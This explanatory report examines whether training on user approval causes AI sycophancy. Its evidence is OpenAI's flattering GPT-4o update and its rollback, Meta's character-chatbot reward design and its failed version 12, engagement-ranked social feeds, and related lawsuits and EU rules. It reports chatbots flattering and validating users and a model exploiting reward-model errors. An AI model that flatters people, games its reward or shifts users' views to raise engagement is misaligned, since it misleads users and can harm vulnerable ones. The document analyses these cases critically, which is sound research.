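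Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called that decision wrong. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, it could see that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

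### What employees said later

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had produced many candidates for the April update and tested the best few on users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The article gives no figure for how much more likely.

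OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss it. The team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. HH's performance figures outweighed these objections.

After the release, staff examined what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their conclusion was firmer than OpenAI's public explanation, which attributed the problem to several changes. It is the best evidence from any product that training on approval caused sycophancy, because the staff could inspect the training. Repeating the update without the thumbs-up signal and comparing the two models could confirm it, but neither account mentions such a comparison.

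The new signal may not have been the whole cause, either. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, and GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. If the thumbs-up signal was new in April, it can't explain GG's sycophancy. That might have come from training on other human judgements, but it might also have come from the text the model had imitated or the years Model Behavior had spent making ChatGPT warmer.

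The flattery also reached people who didn't want it. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. This looks more like the threshold shift that Zhang and colleagues found, in which a chatbot becomes more ready to please everyone, than like targeting users who reward flattery.

### Harm and engagement

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases are a strong reason to worry about the product, but they can't show how much reward training contributed. Company leaders were already receiving strange emails from users in March, before HH existed.

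Figures on use have a similar limitation. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 other people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, but lonely or distressed people may also turn to a chatbot more often. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure doesn't show how many cases ChatGPT caused, because we don't know how many of these people would have shown the same signs without a chatbot.

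OpenAI made its next default model, GPT-5, less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was colder. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can therefore favour a more flattering model for commercial reasons even if the model's training reward doesn't measure engagement.

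### Meta trains around the thumbs-up

Meta's engineers described the problem with users' ratings in detail. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on 15 versions of a model that plays characters for people to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was engagement, which they measured by breadth and depth over seven-day A/B tests. Breadth is the average share of the test's periods in which a person used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all.

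No one can train a model directly on next week's engagement, so the engineers built substitutes. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, which gave a reward model of the usual kind. Other models predicted users' reactions, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. In a small study, the predictions of continuing and of thumbs-ups mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model. Nie and colleagues still judged the user-reaction models unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

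- **Delayed feedback.** People often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful question and give it to the final answer. The model therefore favours long answers over questions.
- **Farewells.** People tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The model learns to score such language highly.
- **Different kinds of conversation.** The balance of positive and negative ratings varies between, say, romantic role-play and making images. The model can predict ratings by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
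- **Earlier messages.** The model relies too much on whether the user already seemed satisfied before the latest reply.

The last two faults don't necessarily favour flattery, because they can raise or lower the score of every possible reply to a message by the same amount. They still leave the model with less information about which reply is better.

The farewell problem matters more for explaining sycophancy. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 10% of farewells and 2% of other replies, however good the replies are. A model fitted to these ratings will learn that farewell language earns a thumbs up five times as often, and a chatbot trained on its scores will use more of that language mid-conversation. But the users may have been rating the whole conversation and have no weakness for flattery. The chatbot would then be exploiting a mistake in how the reward assigns credit, not a human bias.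 Nie and colleagues say this problem reproduces the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT, so some of GPT-4o's flattery may have had the same origin.

### The failure of version 12

Before a release, Nie and colleagues checked how often their reward models preferred the new version's replies to the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% according to a reward model trained on public users' conversations, but 43.7% according to one trained on internal testers' conversations. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions.

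Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. Predicted quality rose while actual engagement fell, as expected when a system exploits errors in its reward model. They cite the failure as a further reason not to use user-reaction models directly in reinforcement learning. However, they attribute version 12's failure to a reward model fitted too closely to user traffic, and do not establish that thumbs-ups were responsible.

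In response, they kept the annotators' preferences as the main reward and used the predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations only as extra scores in rejection sampling. This method trains the next version to imitate the best-scoring of several replies, if that reply scores well enough. They also aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning. Later versions did better, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

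This is good evidence that developers can notice an incentive to flatter and reduce it without giving up reward training. The incentive remains, because choosing the best of several replies still favours whatever the scores overrate. The safeguards also did more to protect engagement than users. Version 12 counted as a failure because people used it less, and a version that kept people talking by flattering them might have passed.

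The engineers did monitor twelve features of the replies, including needless refusals and lecturing. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. The replies could have become kinder or more flattering, and none of the twelve measures distinguishes kindness from flattery or records how people felt afterwards. Higher engagement also does not imply exploitation. For example, letting users request pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and this may just be because people liked the pictures.

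One of Meta's tests supports the view that habits can spread without being rewarded. The engineers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the trained model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The reward model might still have favoured excited wording that tends to come with emojis, but the result shows that correcting a reward may not stop a behaviour from becoming more common.

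### Recommenders and predictable people

Recommender systems have learned from clicks for decades. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell claimed that these systems gain by making people more predictable. He suggested that maximising clicks could push people towards political extremes, since the clicks of people with extreme views are easier to predict.

A program can get more clicks from a reader whose interests are more predictable. If a reader wants politics on half of all days and sport on the rest, and clicks only when the first item matches, a program that can't tell which day is which averages half a click a day whatever it shows. If the reader came to want politics nine days in ten, the program could show politics every day and average 0.9 clicks, even if the reader enjoyed no item more than before.

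The usual objection is that many recommenders don't plan that far ahead. They predict a person's immediate reactions to each item and put the items with the best predictions first. For example, ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 multiplied the predicted chance of each reaction by a weight, such as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, and added up the results. This kind of scoring doesn't reward a system for giving up clicks today to make a reader more predictable next month.

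This answers the claim about planning, but users' interests can still change. If each political item makes a reader slightly keener on politics, a program that always shows the item most likely to be clicked will keep showing politics once political items take the lead. In simulations, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found such a drift even with a recommender based only on users' current desires. Some companies have also tried optimising for longer-term engagement. In 2019 Google researchers reported that SlateQ, a reinforcement learning method that counts later engagement, beat a system that counted only immediate engagement in live tests on YouTube.

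A/B tests can also select for effects that take days to appear. Meta's reinforcement learning scored one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed, so a reply got no reward for bringing someone back days later. The seven-day tests did count such visits, and OpenAI favoured a version whose users returned daily. Choosing versions this way resembles the population-based training in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, which repeatedly copied the programs whose users had become more predictable. The selection pressure is weaker than in training, because a company compares only a handful of versions at a time. People also return to products because they are useful.

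Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each program to different users at intervals so that it doesn't benefit from changes it has caused. A company could adapt this by reassigning people to a random test version every day. Each version would then get little special credit for making people dependent on it. But the company would also miss slow benefits, such as students gradually learning more from a tutor.

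### What ranking by engagement does to a feed

Field studies give clearer evidence about what engagement ranking selects than about why it selects it. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 Twitter users to rate tweets that the engagement algorithm had chosen for them and tweets they would have seen in a chronological feed. Their results, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, include these figures for political tweets.

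| Political tweets that express | Engagement ranking | Chronological order |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 62% | 52% |
| Hostility towards the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Because each person rated tweets from both feeds, differences between people can't explain the gap. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political tweets. This fits the definition of exploitation fairly well. If people reacted only to posts they were glad to have seen, the algorithm would be less likely to show them angry ones. But people may enjoy a political fight more than they admit in a survey, and a reply can be a considered correction. Twitter's engineers had also chosen to count one reply as much as 27 likes, and the same method with different weights could have produced a different feed.

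When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility. But it may also have shown people more of their own side's views, which would be a drawback of ranking by stated preferences.

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This helps explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, found no clear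 effect on political attitudes.

In another experiment on X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content 1,256 people saw over ten days before the 2024 US election. Seeing less of it made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by about the same amount. Together with the audit by Milli and colleagues, this suggests how engagement ranking could change attitudes. However, X's algorithm had changed between the two studies, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility between parties.

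These experiments show that a feed can change people's opinions and which accounts they follow, sometimes lastingly. They didn't measure whether users became easier to predict, or whether changing them increased the algorithm's reward. Russell could be right about what maximising clicks favours even if the political shifts on X were a side effect of ranking posts by immediate reactions.

### Intent in court and in law

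Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states allege the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, citing sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports OpenAI's reply that it has built in protections for children and will continue to improve them.

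The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) introduces non-binding guidance on the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines apply the ban even to unintended manipulation, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It adds that they exempt unintended manipulation that is incidental if the company took suitable precautions.

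### Which cases identify the cause

The GPT-4o case comes closest to showing that reward optimisation causes flattery, because OpenAI changed the reward, saw sycophancy increase and traced the problem to the weight it had given to approval. Changes to memory and data may also have contributed, and the flattery in GG needs some further explanation. Meta's version 12 is a clear case of optimising a reward model too hard, but the engineers documented a drop in engagement, not exploitation of users. On Twitter, the comparison of two feeds for the same people shows that engagement ranking caused the extra anger. That ranking relied on predictions of immediate reactions, so a system can produce this result without planning to change anyone.

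Other causes fit the remaining evidence equally well. Distress among heavy ChatGPT users could come from the chatbot, problems they already had, or both. A warm or flattering tone could come from training for approval, imitation of human text, or a deliberate product decision. The political shift on X could be a by-product of which posts drew reactions that year.
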